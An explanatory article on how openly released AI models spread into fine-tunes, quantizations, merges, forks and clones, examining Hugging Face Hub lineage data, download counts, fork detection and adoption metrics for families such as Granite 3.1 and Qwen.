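# How fast openly released research artifacts spread into derivatives and clones

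## What does it mean for a released artifact to spread?

Research groups in artificial intelligence and robotics publish more than papers. Many also release the things that the papers describe: a model's trained parameters (its weights), the code behind it, a dataset, or the drawings for a robot arm. Each of these is a research artifact, meaning anything that a group can release for others to use. Once an artifact is public, other people download it, change it, copy it and build on it, and diffusion is the usual word for that spread. (Some image generators use a technique also called diffusion, which is unrelated.)

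Most of the evidence about how AI models spread comes from the Hub, a public library of models run by the company Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces the Hub's start to 2019, when people used it to get the early language models BERT and GPT-2. By July 2026 it held 2.9 million model repositories, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on working out which model came from which. A typical entry is an open-weight model, meaning that other people can download its trained parameters, whatever the licence. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source is stricter and also requires detailed information about the training data. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025 downloads of models that were open-weight but not open source overtook downloads of open-source models for the first time.

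### The Granite 3.1 family

*IBM Granite 3.1* (Soule and Bergmann, 2024) announced a set of language models on 18 December 2024, in several sizes and under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the connections among 1.86 million models in a snapshot of the Hub. Its Granite 3.1 tree has 147 members: IBM's base model and 146 derivatives, which are artifacts made by modifying a released one. Eighteen of the derivatives came directly from the base model, and sixteen of those have no recorded descendants. The other two account, very unequally, for the remaining 128 models, and the tree spans five generations.

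An artifact's lineage is the record of which artifacts it came from, and researchers describe it using terms from genealogy. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), the root of a tree is a pretrained model before any fine-tuning, every other model has exactly one parent, and siblings share a parent.

Real records can leave out part of a model's family. The Hub page for IBM's *Granite-3.1-8B-Base* lists 4 fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Laufer and colleagues count 5 and 13 for the root of their tree, so although they don't give that model's size, it is very probably this one. But IBM made the model by training Granite 3.0 on about 500 billion more tokens of text so that it could handle longer documents, which means the recorded tree starts partway down the real one. Different sizes of a release also tend to count as separate families, so derivatives of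 IBM's smaller Granite 3.1 models would fall outside the 146.

The tree also depends on what uploaders report. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that someone who uploads a derivative can name its parent in a field of the model's description, and the Hub's software then infers how the two are related. Many uploaders leave the field empty, so it seems safest to read 146 as a minimum.

### Ways of building on a release

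A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on new data. IBM's *granite-3.2-8b-instruct* is a fine-tune of Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, with extra training in reasoning through a problem before answering. The training raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a test built from difficult user requests, from 37.58 to 55.25. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, barely changed, from 66.77 to 66.79.

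Fine-tuning in this full sense changes the model's parameters. An adapter leaves them unchanged and adds a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. One adapter for IBM Research's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* lets the model attach a calibrated certainty score to its answers, so that answers it marks as 80% certain should be right about 80% of the time. The file for an earlier version of the adapter, *granite-uncertainty-3.0-8b-lora*, takes up 8.54 MB, which is small enough to email to anyone who already has the model. A full model of the same class, *granite-3.1-8b-instruct*, takes up 16.3 GB, about 1,900 times as much.

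A quantization is a copy of a model at lower numerical precision. It needs less memory, so it runs on cheaper hardware, but it usually loses some quality. For example, the Hub user Triangle104 made *granite-3.1-8b-base-Q4_K_S-GGUF* by converting IBM's base model from sixteen bits per parameter to roughly four, using a ready-made conversion tool on the Hub and no training.

Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into a new one, needs no additional training either, as Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues point out in *Arcee's MergeKit*. For instance, *Llama3 base instruct SLERP* blends Meta's Llama 3 8B with the instruction-following version of the same model, in proportions that change from layer to layer. The merging software, *mergekit*, can run on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Because a merged model has at least two parents, a family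 "tree" that includes merges is strictly a more general kind of graph.

Code spreads through forks, which are copies of a repository that their new owners can change separately from the original. For example, a researcher who wants mergekit to blend models in a new way can fork the repository and add the method without asking the original developers.

A clone is a copy that does what the original does, with little change. A workshop that manufactures robot arms from a university's released plans is making clones. Models are cloned too. Unsloth, a group that repackages models, has its own copy of IBM's *Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct* (2025) on the Hub with IBM's description intact, and the Hub traces that copy back to the Granite 3.1 base. Another user's re-upload of IBM's *Granite-3.1-8B-Base* (2024) lists no parent model, so a researcher who built a family tree of models from the Hub's records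 would miss it.

In a replication, other people use public descriptions to rebuild an artifact whose files its makers did not release. The standard example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing its weights. Meta set out to match it and published the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Both dates come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a collection of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Longpre and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits weights from another model; sharing the same architecture or code is not enough. By that rule, OPT-175B is not a derivative of GPT-3, even though Meta built it as a copy.

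### Speed, breadth and depth

Someone who says a release "took off" could mean that derivatives appeared soon (speed), that there are many of them (breadth), or that people built on the derivatives (depth). A release can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

Speed is how soon derivatives appear. Quantizations can appear on the day a model is released. IBM (2024) announced Granite 3.0, the predecessor of the running example, on 21 October 2024, and the upload log of bartowski (2024), a Hub user who had no part in making the model, lists 23 lower-precision versions of the 8B Instruct model with that date. Conversion is nearly automatic, so a quick first derivative is weak evidence that anyone has put work into a model. Granite 3.2, which required new training, came out on 26 February 2025, ten weeks after Granite 3.1, even though IBM had the advantage of having built the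 parent. A speed figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of derivative it refers to.

Breadth is how many derivatives there are and who made them. Both are hard to measure. Bartowski's 23 versions sit in one repository, so the Hub would count them as a single derivative. A count can also exaggerate breadth. LM Studio's *granite 3.1 8b instruct by Ibm-Granite* is one of 29 quantizations that the Hub lists for one member of the Granite 3.1 family. These conversions are useful because they let the model run on more machines, but they don't give it 29 new abilities. A large number of derivatives can also come from fairly few makers. The conversion on LM Studio's page is bartowski's work again, and Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who repackage other people's models and train none from scratch. Three of these groups accounted for more than 22%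 of recent downloads.

Depth is the number of generations. For example, an individual developer, ruslanmv, published *granite-3.1-8b-Reasoning*, a reasoning version of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, and another user, cgus, then quantized it as *granite-3.1-8b-Reasoning-exl2*. Someone who downloads the quantized version relies on two strangers as well as on IBM. Laufer and colleagues note that quantizations and adapters are far less likely to have derivatives of their own, so depth comes mostly from fine-tunes.

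Breadth and depth are independent. A tree with 146 derivatives could have all of them made directly from the base model, in a single generation, or each made from the one before, in 146 generations. Granite 3.1 is much closer to the first case, as are most of the trees that Laufer and colleagues measured, although a number of models in their data are nearly 40 generations deep.

### The S-shaped curve

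A diffusion curve shows both speed and breadth by plotting the cumulative number of derivatives, copies or users against the time since release. The curve is typically S-shaped. The count grows slowly at first, while few people have heard of the artifact or know what to do with it. It then grows faster, and finally levels off at a level called the ceiling.

The idea is much older than AI. In the 1940s the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied how farmers took up a new kind of seed corn, and found that farmers learned from one another and did not simply respond to prices. Everett Rogers made the general pattern famous in the 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, offered a simple mechanism. Some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others because they see it in use. Early on there are few users to imitate. Late on there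 are few people left to do the imitating. Growth is fastest in between, when there are plenty of both. (The mechanism has an exact mathematical form, which matters for predicting a curve from its first weeks.)

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest connected families in their data and found S-curves there too. This is suggestive, but ten families picked because they grew large can't show how an ordinary release behaves. Seed corn adoption has a natural ceiling because a region has only so many farmers, but nothing comparable limits the number of fine-tunes, and one person can upload dozens of models. A family may well stop growing because people have moved on to something newer. For example, IBM now opens its page for the Granite 3.1 base model by directing visitors to Granite 3.3. In that case, a forecaster would be wrong to read the flat part of the curve as the limit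 of demand.

### Two clocks

When an artifact's files are public, as assumed so far, its spread is measured by how quickly other people modify it after release. If the makers describe an artifact but withhold its files, the relevant measure is the replication lag, which is how long others take to build something comparable.

Derivatives and clones can take very different amounts of time to appear. Granite 3.0 had quantized copies within a day, while Rethink Priorities puts the time to the first successful explicit replication of GPT-3 at 23 months. The GPT-3 figure depends heavily on what counts as success. DeepMind, a well-funded rival, had trained a better model, Gopher, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but it took the full 23 months for anyone outside a few companies to get comparable weights. The figure also depends on the starting point. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI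 could have had the GPT-3 paper ready about four months earlier, and counting from the announcement leaves those months out.

A forecaster needs both the modification clock and the replication lag because how soon other people have a model depends on whether its weights are published. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with some worrying new ability. If it publishes the weights, other people need only enough time to shrink the model and adapt it, which may be days or weeks. If it keeps the weights, outsiders must first wait for somebody else to build and release a comparable model, and only then can they start modifying it. Going by the GPT-3 case, the rebuilding would take up nearly all of the total time.

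Release also changes how many people can run a model. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, all publicly known models like it came from machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or state bodies. It thought that once weights for such models were available, hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and money to run one themselves. A related measure, the capability lag, tracks levels of performance rather than individual models. It is the time from the first closed model at a given level to the first open-weight model at that level.

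Makers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In a staged release, they publish an artifact in steps, by size (a small version before the large one), by audience (approved researchers before the public) or by date. Each step delays when the people who have to wait can start modifying the artifact, and people disagree about how useful that delay is.

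## How are derivatives, downloads and forks counted, and what do the counts miss?

To plot a model's diffusion curve, a researcher needs a list of its derivatives and a date for each one. Laufer and colleagues built their list from the public records of the Hugging Face Hub, which other studies of model families also use.

### From tags to family trees

The first step is to copy the Hub's catalogue. Hugging Face lets a program request lists of models, but each list holds at most 1,000, so Laufer and colleagues requested one after another until they had listed all 1.86 million models. Each entry gives the model's name, uploader, creation date, downloads, likes and tags. They then fetched the model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write, with a separate request for each model. About a third of the models had no card.

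The tags link models to their parents. A fine-tune's tag is `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's name, and adapters, quantizations and merges have their own tags. A program draws an arrow from each named parent to the model that carries the tag. Models joined by arrows, directly or through other models, form one family. When Laufer and colleagues compared parents with their children, they kept only the fine-tuning arrows, so that no model had more than one parent.

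The creation dates show how a model family grew over time, but they are unreliable for older models. Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and gave every existing model that date. BERT and GPT-2, on the Hub since 2019, therefore appear to have been created on the same day as all their early derivatives. A growth curve for such a family starts with a vertical jump, which hides how quickly the first derivatives arrived. Later dates are accurate, but they record when the uploader created the repository rather than when it became public. If a laboratory sets up a private repository a week before launch, the first outside derivatives will appear to have taken a week longer than they did.

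A parent tag can also fail to name the parent. One Hugging Face listing from August 2026 includes an adapter whose tag gives a local folder path, under `/cache/models/`, instead of the parent's name. Presumably the training software filled in the path it had loaded the parent from. A person could guess the parent from the folder's name, but a program that looks up that path on the Hub will find nothing.

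Researchers then decide which derivatives to keep. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 leading open language models and counts a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its parent is on that list. It also leaves out copies repackaged to run on people's own machines, in file formats such as GGUF and MLX, because popular small models attract so many of them.

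These filters are reasonable, but they change what the count measures. The root of the Granite 3.1 tree has 18 direct derivatives, 13 of them quantizations, so the ATOM rules might leave only five, or fewer if some of those found almost no users. Laufer and colleagues' unfiltered count better measures how many copies and modifications exist, while Lambert and Brand's is closer to the number of people who did some training of their own and attracted at least a little interest. The repackaged copies that the ATOM filters remove are important for judging whether a capability has reached cheap hardware.

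### What one download is

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the Hub's servers for a model's files. A person who clicks a link adds one to the total, and so does each run of a script that fetches the model when it starts.

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had internal logs and could count downloads more strictly. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million then on the Hub, accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

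Old models still looked suspiciously popular, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to automated downloads. For example, the test suite for vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly downloads OPT-125M, a very small and rarely used relative of Meta's OPT-175B. For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This should remove much of the test traffic, but it also excludes downloads by people who use models more than a year old for real work. The filtered count is therefore better for measuring current popularity than total spread.

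Researchers must also choose whom to credit for a download. A download of a quantized copy of Granite, for example, can be credited to the person who made the copy or to IBM. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use each for different analyses. Crediting the base model seems right for tracking a capability, since the capability came from that model. Crediting the uploader shows who supplies the files.

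Download totals from different sources can be inconsistent. Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Longpre and colleagues' data include 2.2 billion downloads for the entire Hub from June 2020 to August 2025. Downloads were growing quickly, so part of the difference is probably real, but the two totals aren't directly comparable.

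Published figures for the share of barely used models disagree. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in March that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, which fits what Longpre and colleagues found. By the company's August report the share was 85.6%, according to a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. New uploads can't explain the jump. The Hub held 2.96 million models at the end of July, so 85.6% would leave only about 426,000 with 200 downloads or more. That is half as many as Longpre and colleagues had counted a year earlier, and a model's lifetime download count can't fall. It is much more likely that the two figures follow different counting rules than that users had deleted hundreds of thousands of well-used models.

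These figures all concern fetching a model, which is different from using it. Lambert and Brand checked their download figures against OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models and publishes how much text each one handles. Both sources show Chinese models overtaking American ones, but they agree less about individual companies. Meta no longer appeared in OpenRouter's figures by January 2026, yet 11% of the new derivatives in February were still based on a Llama model. (OpenRouter supplied only each month's ten most used models, so Meta's share may have been small rather than zero.) Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of use because its selection of models and its user base are limited. The comparison seems most useful as a warning that people can keep modifying a model after they stop sending it requests through OpenRouter.

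### Five counts of Qwen's derivatives

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has more derivatives than any other family on the Hub. It also shows how much the counting rule matters, because Hugging Face and Alibaba published five different totals for it in 2026. Hugging Face published two in March and a third in its August report, *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, in a passage quoted by the technology analysis firm Constellation Research. Alibaba gave a fourth in an emailed statement that Rai reported a day later. The most recent comes from Hugging Face's autumn report, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Hugging Face最新报告*.

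| Published in 2026 | Qwen derivatives | Whose count | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | more than 113,000 | Hugging Face | derivatives of the Qwen family |
| 17 March | over 200,000 | Hugging Face | every model that tags Qwen |
| 14 August | 151,448 | Hugging Face | Qwen-based models on the Hub |
| 15 August | more than 300,000 | Alibaba | not stated |
| 30 November | more than 170,000 | Hugging Face | models built on Qwen |

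Growth can explain most of the differences among 113,000, 151,448 and 170,000. Hugging Face's August report put the increase at roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. At that pace, the 150 days between the March and August reports would add 27,000 to 31,500 derivatives, but the count rose by about 38,000. The March figure would fit if it was already a month or two old when Hugging Face published it. The same pace from mid-August to the end of November gives a total of 171,000 to 174,000, close to the autumn report's 170,000. So these three counts probably follow the same rule, or nearly the same one.

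Hugging Face published the 113,000 and 200,000 figures on the same day, so growth can't explain the difference. The larger figure includes every model with a Qwen tag, which may mean only that the model shares Qwen's architecture or that its uploader wanted people searching for Qwen to find it. But many of the extra models could be derivatives whose uploaders never named the parent. The true number for March was therefore very likely above 113,000, though it's hard to say by how much.

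Alibaba's total is about twice what Hugging Face had reported the day before. CCPIT, China's council for promoting international trade, gives 151,448 as the figure for Hugging Face alone, which suggests that Alibaba was also counting models on other platforms. But a looser counting rule could explain most of the difference. If the number of models with a Qwen tag grew in proportion to the stricter count, it would have reached about 268,000 by August on Hugging Face alone. Alibaba didn't explain its rule, so both explanations are possible.

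Hugging Face's figure for Qwen may be too low for another reason. Its August report ranks Unsloth, which repackages other people's models, as the third-largest source of derivatives. This suggests that Hugging Face credits each derivative to the account that owns its named parent model. If so, a fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model would count for Unsloth, and tracing every derivative back to its original model would raise Qwen's total.

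Comparing families under one rule is safer than comparing totals from different sources, but the ratio still depends on what is being compared. In the August report, Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined, and its derivative count is 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories. Both ratios use the same Qwen total from the same day.

### Forks with and without the button

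Software researchers met the same problem earlier. When a developer uses the fork button on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, GitHub records the original repository as the parent. Most research on forks relies on these records. But if a developer downloads a repository and uploads it as a new project, GitHub has no link between the two. Many Linux developers do this, so GitHub hosts several complete copies of the Linux kernel's history that it doesn't list as forks of the main repository.

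Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020), in *Forking Without Clicking*, measured how many forks the register misses by looking for shared history. When a developer saves a set of changes with a tool such as Git, the tool creates a commit and gives it an identifier calculated from its contents and the commits before it. Two repositories that contain the same identifier therefore almost certainly share history, wherever they are hosted. They also tried a looser test, which matches two repositories if their complete source files were ever identical. This catches copies that lost their original commits when they moved between version-control systems.

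They ran the comparison on 41.4 million non-empty repositories that appeared both in a database of GitHub's records and in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. The button's records put 18.5 million of them in families of forks. Shared commits raised the number to 20.1 million, and identical source files to 25.3 million. A study that relies on the button alone could therefore overlook between 1.6 million and 6.8 million repositories. (All of these totals include the original repository in each family. Without the originals, the button's records contain about 16.1 million forks.)

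Pietri and colleagues declined to say which test comes closest to what developers mean by a fork. The looser test, identical files, must produce some false matches, since two strangers who start from the same project template will have identical files on the first day. Shared commits are more convincing evidence, but they don't show which repository came first. They can also link unrelated projects, because a repository that combines code from two of them puts all three in a single family. The largest family found through shared commits was 17 times the size of the largest in GitHub's fork-button records, and the largest found through identical files was 157 times the size. When Pietri and colleagues grouped only repositories that all shared history with one another, the giant family broke up and the family sizes looked much like those in GitHub's records.

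Fork counts can also overstate spread. GitHub encourages contributors to fork a project even if they only want to correct one line and send the correction back. A large number of forks may therefore come mostly from people helping the original project rather than building something new from its code.

### Inferring a missing parent from the weights

A model's weights, like commits, can be evidence of shared history. *modelDNA* and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* both address how to recover a model's origins, which matters most when the uploader has left the parent field empty. A plain re-upload is the easiest case because identical files produce identical hashes. Training changes the weights, so tracing a fine-tune requires measuring how far its weights are from another model's.

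Fine-tuning changes a parent model's parameters, usually by an amount that is small relative to the parameters themselves, so the child's parameters stay close to the parent's. Two models that started training from different random values end up far apart, even if they have the same architecture. A short distance between two models' parameters is therefore strong evidence that the models are related.

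The simplest way to turn distances between models into a tree is to join the models using the links with the smallest total length. Suppose two people separately fine-tune the same parent, each moving it by a distance of 1. With billions of parameters, two unrelated changes tend to be nearly at right angles, which puts the siblings about 1.41 (the square root of 2) apart. The correct tree links both siblings to the parent and has a total length of 2, which is shorter than the roughly 2.41 needed to link one sibling to the parent and the other to its sibling.

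The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so researchers need other clues to identify the ancestor. One is that models with larger weights tend to sit higher in the family tree, a finding by Sclocchi and colleagues that Laufer and colleagues report. The task is easier if the researcher already knows which pretrained model is the root, because every link in the tree must then point away from it.

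This approach depends on having every intermediate model in the sample. If the parent in the example were private or deleted, the shortest link would join the two siblings, and one would look like the other's parent, adding a generation that never existed. If the missing model were in the middle of a chain, the tree would link its parent directly to its child, and a real generation would disappear. Gaps in the sample can therefore make a family look deeper or shallower than it is, and the finished tree doesn't show which has happened.

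Some derivatives don't fit the method well. A tree that allows each model only one parent omits part of a merged model's ancestry. A researcher must combine an adapter with its base model before placing it in the tree, which requires already having a good idea of what the base model is. Additional training becomes a bigger problem the longer it lasts. IBM's 500 billion extra tokens presumably moved Granite 3.1 much further from its predecessor than a short fine-tune would have.

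Scale is another obstacle. The Hub had 2.9 million models in July 2026, which makes more than 4 trillion pairs to compare, and a single 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB. A researcher has to narrow the search first, for instance by comparing only models whose layers have the same dimensions.

Any such method is probably less accurate on models with no parent tag, where it is needed, than it is in tests. Testing requires models with known parents, and the obvious source is models whose uploaders filled in the parent tag. Those uploaders are probably tidier than average. They are more likely than others to have started from a well-known public model and less likely to have used an unnamed one from a private folder.

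### Which way the errors push

Missing parent tags make model families look smaller and shallower than they are. A fine-tune with no recorded parent looks like an original model, and its descendants appear to form a separate family. To address this, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models by hand, which is feasible only for the most popular models.

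Spam, by contrast, inflates the counts, and requiring a few downloads doesn't always filter it out. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead as a base for new derivatives to as early as June 2024, but they attribute an outlier in that month's data mostly to spam that got through their filter. Meta's share of new derivatives then peaked at 44% in August. The June date therefore looks doubtful, although Qwen's later lead is far too large and persistent to be explained by one month of bad data.

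Automated downloads inflate the totals especially for small models, since developers prefer to test their software on models that load quickly. Lambert and Brand suspect the effect is stronger for models with unusual architectures, because a test suite may use one small model to represent every model with that architecture.

The counts miss private use, which could well be the largest omission. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers without contacting the Hub again. Cloud providers also keep their own copies, and a firm that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records has good reason not to publish the result. The counts are therefore too low, probably by more for the large models that businesses deploy than for the small ones that hobbyists share.

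Counts from a single hub also miss activity on other hubs, and they miss more for some models than for others. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes that Alibaba also updates Qwen on its own platform, ModelScope, so a comparison of Qwen with Llama that uses only Hugging Face counts is likely to miss more of Qwen's spread than of Llama's. Robot hardware is even harder to count because it has no registry.

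Deleted repositories distort the shape of the curve as well as its height. A snapshot such as Laufer and colleagues' contains only the models that were public on the day they collected it. Derivatives from a model's first weeks have had the most time to be deleted, so a curve drawn from one snapshot tends to make early spread look slower than it was. Daily records, like those Lambert and Brand have kept since July 2025, avoid this problem for anything released since then.

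Recent releases look less successful than they are because they have had little time to gather descendants, so a ranking by total derivatives favors older releases. The effect is worse for depth than for breadth, since a fourth generation can't begin until a third exists. Lambert and Brand use a download measure that adjusts for time and model size. For derivatives, the simplest remedy is to compare families at the same age, say 90 days after release, and leave out any model that hasn't reached that age.

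## How fast and how far do open-weight models spread?

During the first seven months of 2026, Hub users published 180 to 210 new derivatives of Qwen models a day. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, took this as evidence that adoption doesn't depend only on individual launches. That seems right, but Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models (Fortune, 2026), so the average one gains a new derivative about every two and a half days. A few popular sizes probably get most of the derivatives.

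The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, reports that the Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million model repositories. If that growth took seven months, the Hub added about 2,500 a day, and the 200 Qwen derivatives a day were around 8% of new uploads. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen had a much larger share, 69%, of new derivatives in February 2026, but they count only filtered derivatives of leading language models. The 8% is a share of all uploads, including image generators, speech recognisers and models with no recorded parent.

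Outsiders made nearly all the conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format. The AI Wire reports 28,531 of them, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. If Hugging Face counts every conversion as a derivative, these conversions make up about a fifth of the Qwen family.

### Comparing models at the same age

The growth of a whole family doesn't show how quickly any one release spread. For that, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model's downloads with those of successful models of similar size at the same age. They sort models into seven size classes and calculate scores at 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days after release. For a model *m* in size class *b*, *t* days after release, the score is

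RAM(*m*, *t*) = D(*m*, *t*) / C₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here D is the model's cumulative downloads, and C₁₀, the cutoff, is the number of downloads the tenth-ranked model in the size class had at the same age. Each class's ranking covers 20 heavily downloaded models. Lambert and Brand use tenth place rather than the average because one very popular model can raise a class's average roughly tenfold.

A score of 1 is very good. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the cutoff is 24,000 downloads after one week, 84,000 after two weeks, 500,000 after 30 days and 1.5 million after 60 days, while most models on the Hub never reach 200 downloads.

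The table compares GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, with MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model in the same size class. The cutoffs are downloads divided by scores.

| Days since release | Cutoff | GPT-OSS 120B downloads | GPT-OSS 120B score | MiniMax M2.1 downloads | MiniMax M2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22,000 | 429,000 | 19.19 | 93,000 | 4.16 |
| 14 | 77,000 | 788,000 | 10.18 | 195,000 | 2.52 |
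| 30 | 206,000 | 2.7 million | 13.09 | 246,000 | 1.19 |
| 60 | 475,000 | 6.5 million | 13.68 | 323,000 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 475,000 | 10.3 million | 21.68 | 372,000 | 0.78 |
| 180 | 1.06 million | 21.5 million | 20.31 | not yet reached | not yet reached |

Both models were downloaded heavily in their first week, but daily downloads then rose for GPT-OSS and fell for MiniMax M2.1. GPT-OSS went from about 61,000 downloads a day in its first week to about 125,000 a day from the second month to the sixth, with no sign of levelling off. MiniMax M2.1 went from 13,000 a day to fewer than 2,000 in its third month. It got more than half of its 90-day downloads in the first two weeks, whereas GPT-OSS got less than 8% of its own.

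GPT-OSS's score jumps from 13.68 at day 60 to 21.68 at day 90, although it gained 3.8 million downloads in its third month, the same number as in its second. The score rose because the tenth-place cutoff did not change. Fewer models in the pool are old enough to have a 90-day figure than a 60-day one, so the tenth-place figure can fall from one checkpoint to the next. When that happens, Lambert and Brand keep the earlier, higher cutoff. MiniMax's small recovery at 90 days probably has the same cause.

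Lambert and Brand update the pool every quarter, which also changes the cutoffs, so scores from different quarters aren't directly comparable. On Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a site run by their company, GLM-5.3 (released in September 2026) has a seven-day score of 3.39 and about 410,000 downloads. GLM-5, an earlier model from the same Chinese developer, scored 5.93 with 362,000 downloads. If the two models belong to the same size class, the seven-day cutoff had roughly doubled, from 61,000 to about 121,000.

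A model with a low score can still be spreading. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, a score of 0.59. But Lambert and Brand's list for 23 May 2026, when the model was less than 180 days old, shows 16 million downloads, the fourth most in its size class. Unless one of the figures is wrong, it gained over 15 million downloads in less than three months. Such a sudden increase looks more like automated systems starting to fetch the model than a slow growth in popularity.

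### The six-week figure

Hugging Face wrote in its March report that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. The figure describes activity on a model's community tab, not the model's useful life. Every model on the Hub has this tab, where people can leave comments or open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the model's files. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) collected all of this activity for 1.12 million models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any. Activity on a model lasted 43.49 days on average and involved an average of about two participants.

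They also plotted weekly activity for models whose discussions spanned at least 100 days. Even in these long discussions, comments peaked early, fell steeply over roughly the first 50 days and then stayed low.

The six-week mean could overstate or understate how long a typical discussion lasts. It could be too high because a few long discussions pull it above the length of most others, and some of those are long only because of a late question or a bot's message. It could be too low because many models were only weeks old when data collection ended, too young to have had a long discussion. Uploads were growing so fast that the last three months of data contain about 15 times as many new models as the first three.

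A lack of new comments in a model's discussion tab is weak evidence that people have stopped using the model. Choksi and colleagues found that many comments came from people who couldn't get a model to run locally, so comments may stop because somebody has answered the question. Outsiders then have little else to contribute, because nobody can correct a model's weights the way a programmer fixes a faulty line of code. Most pull requests from outsiders only improve the documentation.

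Meanwhile, developers start discussing other models. Choksi and colleagues followed models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips, and saw comments spike at one release, collapse, and spike again at the next. Across the Hub, the last three months of data had almost nine times as many comments as the first three, but the average per model hardly changed (2.61 against 2.75). The models with the most contributors tended to have the steepest declines. So developers discuss one release for roughly six weeks before they turn to another.

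### How concentrated the spread is

Downloads on the Hugging Face Hub are extremely concentrated. Longpre and colleagues report that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the Hub, have 49.6% of all downloads. They arrived at this group by pooling the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. The best-known figure on concentration, from Hugging Face's March report, attributes the same 49.6% to only the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the Hub. This is probably a slip, as the pooled group is 14 times as large.

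Downloads are even more concentrated in the August report, where 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000 models, account for 99.2% of downloads, according to the AI Wire. Automated requests probably explain much of this. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, while Longpre and colleagues' stricter count for the entire Hub over five years was 2.2 billion.

Downloads of new models are much more evenly distributed. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their downloads in that year. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest share, 2.8%, and the top ten together had about 13%. Concentration among developers has fallen too. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. The share held by developers outside the top 20 has since risen from about 20% to more than half, even when downloads of a derivative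 count toward the developer of its base model.

Small models get most of the downloads, partly because there are so many more of them. According to The AI Wire, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face noted in March that, among the ten leading models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters has only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion.

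Fine-tunes cluster heavily around a few parents. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes with the same parent. Each pair gives two models one sibling each, so the average fine-tune has 2 × 119.8 million / 191,072, or about 1,250 siblings. If every parent had ten fine-tunes, the average would be nine. The biggest families dominate this average because it describes the family of a randomly chosen fine-tune, not that of a typical parent.

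When Laufer and colleagues ranked models by number of children, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, came first.

### One base model after another

The leading source of new language model derivatives has changed twice since 2023. Mistral, a French company, had a 57% share in December 2023, thanks to its Mistral 7B and Mixtral models. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month after it released Llama 3.1. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to at least 40% from May 2025 onward, reaching 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand see the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point.

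Fine-tuners can evidently switch to a different base model within months. A new project has no reason to start from last year's model if a better one is available under an acceptable licence, and other people's work on the old model doesn't oblige the project to use it. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

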